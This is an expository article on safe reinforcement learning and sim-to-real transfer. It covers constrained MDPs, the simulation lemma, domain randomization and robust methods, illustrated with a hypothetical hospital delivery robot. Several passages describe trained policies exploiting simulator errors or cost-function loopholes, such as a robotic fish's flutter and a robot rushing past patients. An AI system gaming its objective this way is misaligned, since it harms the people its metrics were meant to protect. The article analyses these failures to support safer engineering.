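# Exploring in simulation and deploying conservatively: how the method works and where its safety assurance fails

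## What it means to explore in simulation and act cautiously in the world

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards actions that earned higher rewards. Programs have reached superhuman play at Go this way, and four-legged robots have learned to cross rough ground. The method becomes a problem where the system's mistakes can hurt someone. One response is to have the system make its dangerous mistakes in a simulator, then follow a deliberately cautious rule of behaviour in the real world.

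### Why the mistakes have to happen somewhere

A system that learns by trial and error has to explore. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that do not look best on present information but that help the system learn about its environment. Some common methods pick an action at random now and then, without considering the harm it might do. Many systems are also "model-free", meaning that they have no internal model for predicting the consequences of an action. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that a model-free learner with no prior knowledge will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and experienced the result.

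Saunders and colleagues took three Atari video games, defined certain events as catastrophic (losing a life on the first level of Road Runner, for instance) and counted how often a learning agent caused them. With no human overseer, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. A heavy penalty greatly reduced the count, but the rate never seemed to settle at zero. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting, because the agent had to cause the catastrophe again from time to time to relearn how bad it was.

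Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contrasts a video game, where losing ten thousand lives doesn't matter, with a robot that drives off a cliff and can't learn from the experience. On this view, an agent needs to avoid some mistakes without a single training example. Engineers can sometimes program this avoidance by hand. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot helicopter that climbs automatically whenever it gets too close to the ground, and note that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand.

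Learning may take millions of attempts. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of the environments in which such systems train, describes how simulation turns a catastrophic physical failure into a harmless reset. The learner still reaches bad states often, but no real people are exposed to them.

### The 2016 proposal

Amodei and colleagues devoted a short paragraph to "simulated exploration" as one of several routes to safer learning. The more a system explores in simulation, they reasoned, the fewer chances it has to cause a catastrophe. It might learn about danger there and then adopt a more conservative policy for exploring the real world. They cautioned that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because a simulator cannot perfectly capture many complex situations.

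Four years later, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020). They compare the agent to an experienced driver in an unfamiliar rental car, who goes slowly and takes wide turns until the car's responses become familiar. The agent first trains in a range of sandbox environments where a catastrophe does not end the attempt. From this variety it learns to predict a spread of possible outcomes for each plan. In the new environment it scores plans pessimistically, either by averaging only the worst half of the predicted outcomes or by subtracting a penalty proportional to the predicted chance of catastrophe. In tests such as steering a simulated car wider than those it had trained on, the agent earned more reward with fewer failures than the methods they compared it with.

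Others have taken a stricter line and tried to do without real-world learning altogether. To describe what they are after takes a few definitions.

### The terms, with a delivery robot

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry medicines and linen between wards. At every time step, the robot reads its sensors and chooses an action, such as a speed and direction. Its **policy** is the rule for choosing an action from the sensor readings. **Reward** is a number that measures progress at the job, here completed deliveries. **Cost** is a separate number that measures what the designers want to keep rare, here 1 for every time step the robot spends too close to a person and 0 otherwise.

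A constrained Markov decision process, or **CMDP**, combines these. It models the task as a series of steps in which the current state and the chosen action set the probabilities of the next state. The aim is the policy with the highest expected total reward among all those whose expected total cost stays within a **cost limit**, written *d*. In the standard form that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set out, the condition is

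E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps, E is the average over all the ways events might go, and γ is a discount factor that makes later costs count for less. The hospital uses a discount factor of 0.99. A robot that was too close to somebody at every step would then total 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the maximum possible. The hospital sets the limit at 5, which a robot reaches if it is too close, on average, in one time step out of twenty.

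Designers set a limit instead of subtracting a fixed fine from the reward because a large enough reward can outweigh the fine. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced a set of test environments for this kind of learning, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is worth the fine. With a limit, the designers choose the acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car stays within that rate.

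The limit applies to an average, though. A robot that keeps its distance in nineteen runs out of twenty and spends the whole of the twentieth pressed up against somebody also has an expected cost of 5. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish this kind of limit from an instantaneous constraint, which has to hold at every step and which engineers often enforce with a separate safety filter. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that safety methods that act during training give guarantees over the distribution of possible outcomes but do not ensure that the constraint holds in each state once the robot is at work.

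In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in simulation to steer a robot through crowds, penalizing it more the deeper the robot intruded into a zone around each pedestrian's present and predicted positions. In simulated crowds like those it trained on, the robot reached its goal without a collision about 97% of the time. The researchers then ran the policy on a physical wheeled robot, with only minor clipping and smoothing of its commands. Using a simulation-trained policy in the real world without any real-world training is called **zero-shot transfer**.

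Differences between the simulator and the real world hinder such transfer. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two gaps that people often confuse. The **reality gap** is the difference between the simulated and the real environment: floors with different friction, noisier sensors, motors that respond late, people who move in ways nobody programmed. The **performance gap** is the difference between what a policy achieves in simulation and in reality. If the delivery robot totals a cost of 4 in the simulator and 9 on the ward, its performance gap, measured in cost, is 5. A slow policy and a fast one may face the same reality gap but have very different performance gaps, because late braking matters less at walking pace.

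Designers usually deal with the reality gap through **domain randomization**. They train the policy in many simulators, each with random friction, mass, sensor noise or delay, hoping that a policy that works in all of them will also work in the real ward.

### Two promises

Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal of safe reinforcement learning as high reward while satisfying safety constraints "during training and deployment". A system can satisfy the constraints in one phase and violate them in the other. A robot learning on a hospital ward could hurt several people in its first month and still end up with a safe policy, or it could train without hurting anyone and then injure a patient on its first day of service. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore recommend separate measures for the total unsafe behavior over the whole of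 training and for whether the final policy meets the safety limit.

Exploring in a simulator guarantees that the robot harms no one while it learns, because it has no physical body that could hit anyone. This holds however crude the simulator is, but it stops holding once training continues on the real machine.

After deployment, the assurance is strictly only that harm stays within the limit, not that there will be none. The split between exploring in simulation and acting cautiously in the world provides the following argument for it.

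1. In the simulator, the policy's expected total cost is within the limit.
2. For the conditions it imitates, the simulator is close enough to reality that the policy's real cost also stays within the limit.
3. The cost function covers the harms that matter.
4. Conditions in the real world stay within those the policy trained on.

If all four premises hold, the safety assurance applies to the deployed robot. If any one of them fails, the robot may act unsafely even if it scored perfectly in the simulator.

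Engineers can check the simulated cost as often as they like because simulated runs are easy to repeat, but it is harder to establish how closely the simulator matches the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can perform very well in simulation by exploiting modelling errors, and that deploying it on a robot can endanger people nearby. In *SPiDR* (2025), As, Qu and colleagues used ordinary domain randomization to train policies for a model race car and a four-legged robot. The policies met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the physical machines.

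People are the hardest thing to simulate accurately. Simulators generally move them along predefined patterns with a few basic reactions. Saunders and colleagues considered accurate simulation of humans infeasible for many tasks, and noted that safety matters most in tasks that involve humans. The delivery robot's cost function depends entirely on where people are.

Caution matters at this point because it leaves room for error. A policy that uses the full allowance of 5 in the simulator has no margin left, while one that totals 2 can go 3 higher on the ward before it crosses the limit, though some of its deliveries will be slower.

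Such a margin doesn't prevent harms that the cost function leaves out. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room, which will probably knock over a vase in its way because its objective doesn't include vases. The hospital's cost function covers only closeness to people, so a robot that blocks the door of the resuscitation room with nobody nearby incurs a cost of zero, even in a flawless simulator. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constraints merely move the problem of specifying good behaviour. They reply that designers can learn cost functions from human data, and that a rule such as not striking people should carry over between tasks more easily than a reward would. That is a fair reason to keep costs separate from rewards, but it doesn't show that any list of costs is complete. Designers can at least lengthen the list. In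 *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave a robot that follows one person through a crowd three separate costs, for its distance from that person, its closeness to everyone else and its closeness to obstacles, each with its own threshold.

Yao and colleagues report that learned crowd-navigation policies that excel under familiar conditions perform much worse outside the range they were trained on. In their own tests, they changed the pedestrians' speed and the rule for how they moved, and had people walk in groups. An ordinary fire drill in a hospital would cause all three changes. Amodei and colleagues write that a learning system in unfamiliar conditions may perform badly while wrongly rating its own performance as good, so the robot might give no warning.

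### The objection that a gap always remains

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, calls sandbox training the most straightforward answer to dangerous exploration but argues that it cannot be enough. No simulation models every relevant feature of the world, so some policies that succeed in simulation will fail outside it. Even the most thorough training leaves some risk of an extremely harmful action after deployment. Barrington raises two further objections about systems that keep learning in the real world. The proposed remedy is to add absolute constraints, which prohibit certain acts regardless of their expected benefit.

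The premise that no simulator is perfect is hardly in dispute, and Aljalbout and colleagues state it themselves. They add that successful transfer does not need a perfect simulator, provided the policy is robust to the differences that remain. Barrington's objection therefore rules out certainty but leaves open how large the risk is for a particular policy in a particular building, which people can investigate.

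The safety assurance is weakest for rare and grave harms. The delivery robot's cost function assigns the same cost of 1 to a step in which the robot brushes past a visitor and a step in which it pins a patient to a bed, and an average over many runs barely registers something that happens once in a million. Prohibiting the gravest acts outright seems a sensible addition, but a robot must recognise an act in order to refrain from it. If it learned to do that in the simulator, the prohibition is also vulnerable to differences between the simulator and the real world.

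In practice, engineers first train a cautious policy across randomized simulators, adding a penalty where they think the simulation is unreliable. They then check the simulator's safety predictions against physical trials and test the new policy before allowing it to act. Once it is in service, they limit what it may do and decide whether it may keep learning.

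## Why a policy that is safe in the simulator can be unsafe outside it

A delivery robot with a total cost of 2 in the simulator has a margin of 3 before it reaches the hospital's limit of 5. That margin may not be enough, because if the simulator is slightly wrong at every step, the real cost can be much higher than the simulated cost.

### Small errors add up

After each action, a simulator assigns a probability to every state that might come next. Suppose the simulator gives the robot a 0.5% chance of ending up too close to somebody when it rounds a certain corner, but the real chance on the ward is 0.6%. The simulator has put 0.001 of the probability on the wrong outcome. This quantity is called the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities.

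The **simulation lemma** turns this error at a single step into a bound on the error in total cost. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, describe it as perhaps the first theoretical result on transfer in reinforcement learning. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, prove it for a fixed policy in this form:

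real cost − simulated cost ≤ c_max/(1−γ) × (ε₀ + γ·ε_T/(1−γ))

Here c_max is the highest cost a single step can incur, and γ is the discount factor. ε₀ is the error in the probabilities of the starting states, and ε_T is the error in the probabilities of the next state, averaged over the situations the policy encounters in the simulator.

The proof relies on the robot's expected future cost from any state being between 0 and c_max/(1−γ), which is 100 here. If the simulator puts a probability of ε on the wrong state, the simulated total is too low by 100ε in the worst case, where the wrong state has a future cost of 0 and the right one has a future cost of 100. An error in the starting state can cause this underestimate once, while an error in the dynamics can cause it after every action. Each dynamics error affects the cost from the next step onward, which explains the extra factor γ, and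 the discounted number of steps is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), also 100 here. Adding the two contributions gives the formula.

In symbols, let V(s) be the policy's real expected future cost from state s, and let T and T̃ be the next-state probabilities in reality and in the simulator. The error from taking action a in state s is

δ(s,a) = Σ [T(s′|s,a) − T̃(s′|s,a)] · V(s′)

summed over all next states s′. If the starting states match, the real cost exceeds the simulated cost by exactly γ/(1−γ) times the average of δ. Because V lies between 0 and c_max/(1−γ), δ can never be larger than c_max/(1−γ) times the total variation distance, and the bound follows.

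For the hospital, c_max = 1 and γ = 0.99. If the starting states match (ε₀ = 0) and the per-step error is 0.001, the real cost could exceed the simulated cost by as much as 100 × (0.99 × 0.001 / 0.01) = 9.9. This is almost twice the limit of 5, so even a policy with a simulated cost of zero would not be guaranteed to stay within the limit. For a margin of 3 to cover the possible gap, the per-step error would have to be about 0.0003 or less.

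This is a worst case, and the formula overstates it. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof adds newly misplaced probability at every step, so the total can exceed 1. With a per-step error of 0.02, the formula gives a maximum excess cost of 198, although the robot's total cost cannot exceed 100. Their corrected bound is about 66. For an error of 0.001, it is 9.0 instead of 9.9.

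No general bound can be lower than theirs, because their two-state example reaches it exactly. If the example is a hospital robot, the simulated robot never comes near anyone, while the real one has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of getting permanently stuck against someone. The cost is 0 in simulation and 9.0 in reality.

Most errors do less damage than the bound allows for. A robot that gets too close usually moves away again, and some errors make the simulated cost too high, which offsets others that make it too low. The bound is therefore a poor forecast for any given ward, but it does explain why a simulator that looks accurate one step at a time can still predict total cost badly.

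In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) measured this effect in neural-network simulators of a four-legged robot, which predict the robot's next state and then run forward on their own predictions. Networks trained only on single-step prediction were more accurate at one step, but two seconds (100 steps) ahead, their error was 2.6 times that of networks trained on longer runs. Deleting the smallest 30% of a network's weights preserved 90% of its predictive skill at one step but only 39% at two seconds. Singh also fine-tuned 18 copies of a published simulator. All 18 predicted better than the original at one step and at eight steps, yet 13 of them produced policies that failed in a separate physics simulation. The work involved no physical robot, but it suggests looking for prediction error that starts small and grows with the length of the run.

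### Training exploits the simulator's errors

The simulation lemma assumes a fixed policy. But training compares many policies and keeps the one with the best score, and a policy can score well because the simulator mispredicts its effects.

Suppose two policies each have a real cost of 5, and the simulator estimates each cost as either 3 or 7, with equal chance and independently of the other. Each estimate is unbiased, since it averages 5. But training keeps the policy with the lower estimate, which is 3 unless both estimates are 7, so the chosen policy's simulated cost averages 4. With ten such policies, that average falls to about 3.004, while the real cost is still 5.

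Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define this effect as the **simulation optimization bias**. They work with reward, so higher is better. Let J(θ,ξ) be the expected reward of policy θ in a simulator with settings ξ, such as mass and friction, and let Ĵₙ(θ) be the policy's average over n simulators with randomly drawn settings. The bias is

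E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ,ξ)]

where each maximum is over all policies. The first term is the score that the best policy on the sample gets on that same sample, averaged over all the samples one might have drawn. The second is the score of the policy that is best over the whole range of settings.

The bias is never negative. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function's values is at least the function's value at the average, because taking a maximum is convex. It can also be shown directly. Let θ* be the policy that is best over the whole range. On any one sample of simulators, the winning policy scores at least as high as θ*. Averaged over all samples, the score of θ* equals its true score, so the winner's average score on its own sample is at least the true score of θ*. The bias is the difference between these two scores. Since the winner's true score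 can't be higher than that of θ*, its simulated score overstates its true score by at least the bias, on average.

Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a person about to be shot straight up from a catapult, who doesn't know whether they are on Mars or Venus. The planets differ in gravity and in the stiffness and initial stretch of the catapult's spring, and the person can only adjust how far the spring extends. The aim is to fly as low as possible on average. To practise in a simulator, the person draws planets at random and chooses the setting with the lowest average flight over those draws. If Mars happens to come up too often, the chosen setting suits Mars too well, and the average over the draws makes it look better than it is. With 30 draws, this bias was about 0.91 metres of height, and it shrank steadily as the number of draws rose.

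Drawing more simulators helps only if the real environment is one of the possible draws, as it is in this example. If every simulator shares a flaw, a policy can exploit it in all of them.

Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, describe such a flaw in their simulator of a soft robotic fish. It calculates the force of the water from the tail's current speed and does not track the wake. That speed depends on stroke size multiplied by frequency, so a tiny, rapid flutter produces as much simulated thrust as a wide, slow stroke. A policy with direct control of the motor settled on the flutter. Limiting the motor's speed did not prevent this, because the policy could make even smaller strokes at a higher frequency. Real fish get their thrust from vortices and large strokes, so the researchers expected the flutter to fail in water, though they acknowledge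 that their experiments do not prove it. They restricted the policy to frequencies at which they had measured the real fish. The restricted policy swam in an outdoor pool without further training and came within 5 cm of a stationary target in 11 of 22 attempts.

The same thing can happen by accident in any laboratory. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies for a small four-legged robot exploited inaccuracies in its simulator during early transfer tests. Signs of exploitation include strange movements that score unusually well and movements outside the range in which anyone has compared the simulator with the robot. On the ward, a robot might take corners at full speed because its simulated wheels never skid.

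### An average can hide a dangerous floor

Domain randomization makes it harder for a policy to exploit the quirks of any single simulator. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos et al., 2021) defines the objective of domain randomization as expected reward over the whole distribution of simulators. If the designers apply the cost limit in the same way, they limit only the average cost, which can stay within the limit even when the cost in one of the simulators exceeds it.

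Suppose that 90% of the hospital's simulated floors are dry and 10% are wet. On a dry floor the robot stops where it should and accumulates a cost of 1. On a wet floor it slides and accumulates a cost of 30. The mean cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, which is within the limit of 5. But a real floor is either wet or dry, and on a wet one the cost is six times the limit.

If the ward's floor is wet one day in ten, the policy's long-run average cost will be 3.9, which is below the limit of 5. That would make the policy acceptable if the hospital cared only about the long-run average, but patients who are there on a wet day share the ward with a robot whose cost is 30. The average is also only right if the designers guessed the proportion of wet floors correctly. It crosses the limit once about 14% of floors are wet, so a ward that mops more often than they assumed could exceed the limit.

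Training can make the imbalance worse. A slower policy might total 3 on dry floors and 5 on wet ones, which gives a mean of 3.2 and stays within the limit on both. The first policy also satisfies the limit on average, and if it delivers faster, it earns more reward. An algorithm that maximizes reward under an average limit will then choose the first policy, even though it slides.

Breaking the simulated cost down by condition can expose this problem. Muratore, Gienger and Peters did something similar for reward on two balancing machines. They changed one property at a time, such as the friction or the delay before a command takes effect, and ran each policy 360 times at every setting. A policy trained only on the standard settings coped worse with changes in ball mass, friction and delay than policies trained on varied simulators. A method that gives extra weight to the worst cases did better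 under difficult conditions, such as low friction, but somewhat worse under ordinary ones. For the delivery robot, the warning sign is a cost that varies widely between floors even though its mean is acceptable.

### Effects that no simulated variant contains

A breakdown by floor works because the simulated variants include wet floors, but many other effects are missing from every variant. Aljalbout and colleagues go through the sources of the reality gap one at a time and, for most of them, describe a symptom that appears on the real robot.

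Contact between objects is one of the largest mismatches between simulation and reality. Real materials deform under pressure, and surfaces alternate between sticking and slipping. To save computing time, simulators often treat bodies as perfectly rigid and let them touch only at single points. This mismatch can cause unexpected slipping or instability. *PGDG* (2026), which presents a method for training two-armed robots from a single demonstration, reports 40 trials of each of four tasks on real hardware. Objects slipping was the main cause of failure in all four tasks. The simulated object was rigid, but the real one was cardboard. Its surface gave way and its edges rounded off, which reduced the grip and changed the direction of the contact forces. Policies that had practised recovering from slips in physically realistic training data still succeeded more often than policies without such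 data, so an effect missing from the simulator need not make a policy fail.

Simulators also rarely include the battery, because its behavior is hard to model. A motor's torque depends on the voltage it receives, and that voltage drops under load and varies with the battery's temperature and age. The real robot can therefore produce less force than the policy needs, especially near the limit of its performance. A delivery robot that brakes with its motors might stop in time at the start of a shift but a little too late at the end.

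Wear acts more slowly, loosening joints and reducing the stiffness of parts, so a policy that passed every test may drift or vibrate months later. Heat also changes how motors and sensors behave. Lupu and colleagues cite overheating as a physical effect that is difficult to model, and warn that the cheaper motors available for their robot are more prone to it. If wear or heat is the cause, the robot's logged cost will rise gradually with no change in the software.

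Simulated motors usually respond at once, but real ones lag behind their commands, and messages between a robot's computers can arrive late or get lost. These problems make the robot move jerkily, overshoot and sometimes freeze. A robot travelling at one metre per second moves another 20 cm during a delay of 0.2 seconds, which may be the whole distance between it and a visitor.

A large reality gap does not always cause a large performance gap. Maloney and colleagues measured their fish's motor only after the pool trials. It responded about 14 milliseconds late and far more weakly than the simulator's ideal motor, yet the policy had reached many of its targets. The policy commanded smooth, rhythmic strokes, which may have made it less dependent on an exact motor response.

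According to Aljalbout and colleagues, a policy may take advantage of false assumptions about how people act. This resembles the fish's flutter. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, a robot that drives straight at them loses no time and receives little penalty, but a real patient with a walking frame may not be able to step aside.

Precautions can also widen the gap. Laboratories often give a real robot protective mechanisms that the simulator lacks, such as virtual walls that the robot is not allowed to cross. A policy trained without such walls may not react to them properly.

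Wider domain randomization can't add effects that the simulator leaves out, because it only varies the numbers in the simulator's equations. Maloney and colleagues varied the coefficients of their fluid model by up to 20% in training. Even tenfold variation would not have exposed the simulated fish to a wake, because the model doesn't represent wakes. Wagenmaker and colleagues study the general case, in which no setting of the simulator's parameters reproduces the real system, and consider domain randomization unlikely to succeed there. In their experiment with a robot arm pushing a puck, a policy transferred directly from the simulator failed in all six real trials.

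Wider ranges sometimes help because they imitate conditions the simulator leaves out. A weak simulated motor resembles a low battery, and a slippery simulated surface resembles soft cardboard in some respects. The later Muratore review recounts an optimistic 1997 hypothesis by the roboticist Nick Jakobi that controllers that work reliably under enough simulated noise will transfer however inaccurate the simulation is. The race car and the four-legged robot that exceeded their cost limits after ordinary domain randomization count against the strong form of this hypothesis. The imitation also holds only under some conditions. When Maloney and colleagues fitted their fluid model to recordings of the real fish, two of the tail fin's five coefficients, one for lift and one for resistance to rotation, came out at more than ten times the head's because they had to compensate for the missing vortices.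 The fit described the strokes in the recordings, but there was no reason to expect it to describe a rapid flutter.

Mathematical guarantees have the same limitation. Tangri and Calliess note that SPiDR, which adds a pessimism penalty during training, guarantees safety only for the range of simulators its designers assume.

### Harms that the cost function gets wrong

Even if simulated and real events matched exactly, the cost function could still misrepresent the harm. The simulation lemma does not rule this out, because Tangri and Calliess assume that the simulator and the real world share one cost function. The lemma can show that the simulated and real cost totals are close, even if neither total measures the harm correctly.

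The hospital's cost function leaves out harms such as a blocked door, and it has a less obvious fault in that it adds 1 for every time step the robot takes to pass a patient. A robot that creeps past in ten steps incurs a cost of 10, while one that rushes past in two steps incurs a cost of 2. The designers wanted the robot to be careful around people, but their function favors speeding past them. The policy will do this even if the simulator is perfect, and the real cost will match the simulated cost exactly. Driving policies trained by self-play (against copies of themselves) found a similar loophole in a rule about red lights.

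A cost function can also measure different things in the simulator and on the ward. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulated rewards often rely on information that no real robot has, such as the exact moment of a collision. The delivery robot's simulator tracks where everyone is, but on the ward the cost comes from sensors, and a laser scanner mounted at waist height may miss a small child or somebody who has fallen. The robot then records a cost of 0 for the steps that matter most. If the hospital uses these records to check the policy, it will miss the problem too.

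Randomizing the simulator more widely does not correct the cost function. The designers could add a thousand kinds of floor, but the same function would score the robot on all of them, and rushing past people would still have the lower cost on each. To find the fault, they have to compare the recorded cost with other evidence, such as staff complaints on a day when it was low or video of a near miss that was logged as zero.

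### Why rare catastrophes are the hardest case

Rare, grave events combine all these difficulties. Suppose the hospital runs ten robots around the clock, each taking ten steps a second, and each robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of crushing a patient at every step. Suppose also that the simulator omits this possibility. By the simulation lemma, the omission can add no more than about 0.00001 to the expected cost, which is negligible against a limit of 5. But together the robots take a billion steps about every four months, so they would crush about three patients a year, and comparing the expected cost with the limit would not reveal this.

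Even if the simulator includes every condition needed for an accident, those conditions may never coincide in training. An accident might require a worn brake, a low battery, a wet floor and a child at the corner. If each occurs independently in one simulated run out of a hundred, all four coincide in one run out of a hundred million, so ten million training runs would probably include no example. Making each condition more common would bring the accident into training, but the designers would first need to know which conditions to choose. Until training includes such a case, it doesn't penalize the policy for causing the accident. Training may even make the accident more likely, if driving fast around that corner saves time on the other 99,999,999 runs.

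A simulator learned from recordings may also lack examples of failure. Singh used a recording of 200 seconds of walking in which the robot never fell, so the part of the network that predicts falls had none to learn from and almost never predicted one. Every simulator that Singh trained from scratch on this recording produced policies that either fell over or stood still in the physics simulation. The published simulator did produce policies that walked, so the approach can work. But an operator who records only safe behaviour, as a hospital would have to, collects almost no information about failures.

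## Training a cautious policy in randomized simulators

A hospital cannot wait until its robots hurt people to learn which conditions its simulator lacks. Its engineers can use domain randomization to vary the conditions they know about, and they can train the robot to be more careful than the penalties in simulation alone would require. Several methods add this caution, and they differ mainly in how much weight they give to the simulators in which a policy does badly.

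### Domain randomization as a procedure

The engineers start with a simulator that they have calibrated against the real robot. They then:

1. choose which parameters to vary, such as floor friction, the weight of the load, sensor noise and motor delay;
2. choose a range or a probability distribution for each parameter;
3. draw a value for every parameter at the start of each simulated run;
4. run the policy and record its rewards and costs;
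5. adjust the policy to raise its average reward over many runs while keeping its average cost within the limit, and go back to step 3.

In symbols, let ξ be one draw of the parameters, and let J(π,ξ) and C(π,ξ) be the expected total reward and cost of policy π in that simulator. Training looks for the policy that achieves

max E[J(π,ξ)] subject to E[C(π,ξ)] ≤ d

where both averages are over the draws of ξ.

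In a 2021 review, Muratore and colleagues trace randomized simulation to 1995, when Nick Jakobi and others added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors during training. They call the result arguably the first transfer from simulation to reality in robotics. Recent methods mostly vary the simulator's own parameters.

Muratore and colleagues complain in their review that papers rarely discuss the details of randomization, although these are crucial. Some parameters, such as the mass of an idealized rolling ball, have no effect on the task, while others, such as the length of a pendulum that a controller has to balance, matter a great deal. Most papers on walking robots emphasize the terrain and the contact with the ground, and for drones it helps to add gusts of wind. Each added parameter also multiplies the number of combinations to cover. With three values per parameter, four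 parameters make 81 combinations and ten make 59,049. The reviewers therefore recommend starting with a few parameters that matter, including at least one that is visible on the screen, such as the size of an object, so that people can check that the values take effect.

Most engineers draw new values once per run, because changing them at every step can produce unphysical motion. If a simulator resizes the cubes in a stack while holding their positions fixed, the cubes either lose contact or overlap, and the stack moves for no physical reason. Random pushes are an exception, and engineers apply them at every step. Values also have to be physically possible. A negative mass can crash the simulation, so careful designers draw the logarithm of the mass, which guarantees that the mass is positive.

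### Ranges that are too narrow, too wide or beside the point

If the ranges are too narrow, they exclude the real ward's conditions, and the policy is never trained for them. If they are too wide, one policy has to handle both very rough and very slippery floors, and it either becomes very slow or fails to learn at all. Measurements of the real robot give a sensible starting point. When engineers estimate friction from experiments, the statistical uncertainty of the estimate suggests how far to vary friction in simulation.

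Widening the range of a parameter doesn't always make a policy safe. In experiments with a simulated race car, As and colleagues trained policies and tested them in a more realistic simulator. They varied a throttle parameter that governs how fast the car can drive, first between 0.4 and 0.6 and eventually between 0.1 and 0.9. The car exceeded its cost limit even with the widest range.

Domain randomization helps little when it varies the wrong parameter. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for five simulated balancing, walking and running tasks, then tested them on machines with altered physical properties. Policies trained in a single simulator met the cost limit in 51% of the tests. Domain randomization raised this to 76% when it varied the same property as the tests, but only to 55% when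 it varied a different one. A hospital that randomizes friction when the problem is brake delay should expect a similarly small gain.

### What theory guarantees about reward

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, worked out when the procedure should succeed without any real-world training. They measure how much less reward a policy earns over a run of H steps in the real environment than the best possible policy for that environment would. This loss differs from the performance gap, which compares one policy's reward in two environments.

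In the core of the proof, there are M equally likely simulators, one of which matches reality exactly, and some policy loses at most B in each. Domain randomization finds the policy with the highest average reward, so that policy's average loss is also at most B, and its total loss over the M simulators is at most MB. Because no loss can be negative, its loss in any single simulator, including the one that matches reality, is at most MB.

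To find a value for B, Chen and colleagues construct a policy with a memory. When the simulators are clearly distinct, it tries informative actions, rules out the simulators that do not fit the results, and then follows the best policy for the one that remains. The resulting bound grows only with powers of the logarithm of H. When some simulators are too alike to tell apart, a different construction gives a bound proportional to

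D × √(M³ H log(MH))

where D is the longest average time the robot needs to get from any state to any other if it takes the best route. Apart from the logarithm, a run a hundred times as long has a bound only ten times as large, so the loss per step shrinks. A policy without memory cannot achieve this in the worst case, because it has no way of working out which floor it is on. A delivery robot with memory can feel itself slide once and brake earlier for the rest of the shift.

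Parameters such as friction vary continuously, so the chance of drawing the exact real environment is zero. The bound then becomes B/ν + Lε, where ν is the probability that a random draw lands within a distance ε of the real environment, and L is how sharply the policy's reward can change between environments that close together. If the parameter ranges exclude the real environment and everything near it, ν is zero and there is no guarantee. If the ranges are very wide, ν is small and the bound is large. For example, suppose a draw is near enough only if each parameter falls in the tenth of its range that contains the real value. Then ν is 1/10 with one parameter and 1/1000 with three independent parameters.

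The assumptions are demanding. The real environment must be one the simulator can produce, and training must find the policy that is best on average. D must also be finite, so the robot must be able to recover from any state. A robot that falls down a staircase cannot recover, and without a finite D the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the run.

The result also applies only to reward and includes no cost limit. The same arithmetic gives almost no information about cost. If the average cost over 20 equally likely simulators is at most 5, the total is at most 100, so the real one's cost is only guaranteed to be at most 100, which is already the maximum possible for the hospital.

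As and colleagues prove that an average limit can fail even when every simulator is almost right. In their example, a risky action earns more reward than a safe one but leads more often to a costly state that the system never leaves. Suppose the risky action leads there with probability 0.51 in every simulator but 0.52 in reality, and the limit equals the action's cost in the simulators. Training chooses the risky action because it earns more and just meets the limit. With the hospital's discount factor, the real cost exceeds the limit by about 1. Training for reward tends to use up the whole allowance, leaving no margin for such an error.

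### Preparing for the worst simulator

The strictest remedy is to require that the policy meet the limit in every simulator. A **robust CMDP** replaces the averages with worst cases over a set of possible environments P:

max over π of [min over P of J(π,P)] subject to [max over P of C(π,P)] ≤ d

If the real environment belongs to the set, the policy also meets the limit there. In the hospital example, where averaging over wet and dry floors allowed a cost of 30 on the wet ones, the policy would fail this condition.

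Finding the worst case is computationally intractable in general, so practical methods approximate it. Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, alternate between training the policy and training an adversary. The policy is updated to improve a combined score of reward and cost, and the adversary changes the environment's dynamics to worsen that score. In tests, their policies were significantly more robust than those trained with the standard algorithms they compared.

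Another difficulty is that the worst environment for reward may not be the worst for cost. For example, a heavy load slows the delivery robot's rounds, while a wet floor brings it too close to people. Solvers that raise a penalty until the policy complies rely on strong duality, which means that the problem with the right penalty has the same optimal value as the original problem with the limit. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) presents an algorithm for robust CMDPs that does not need this property.

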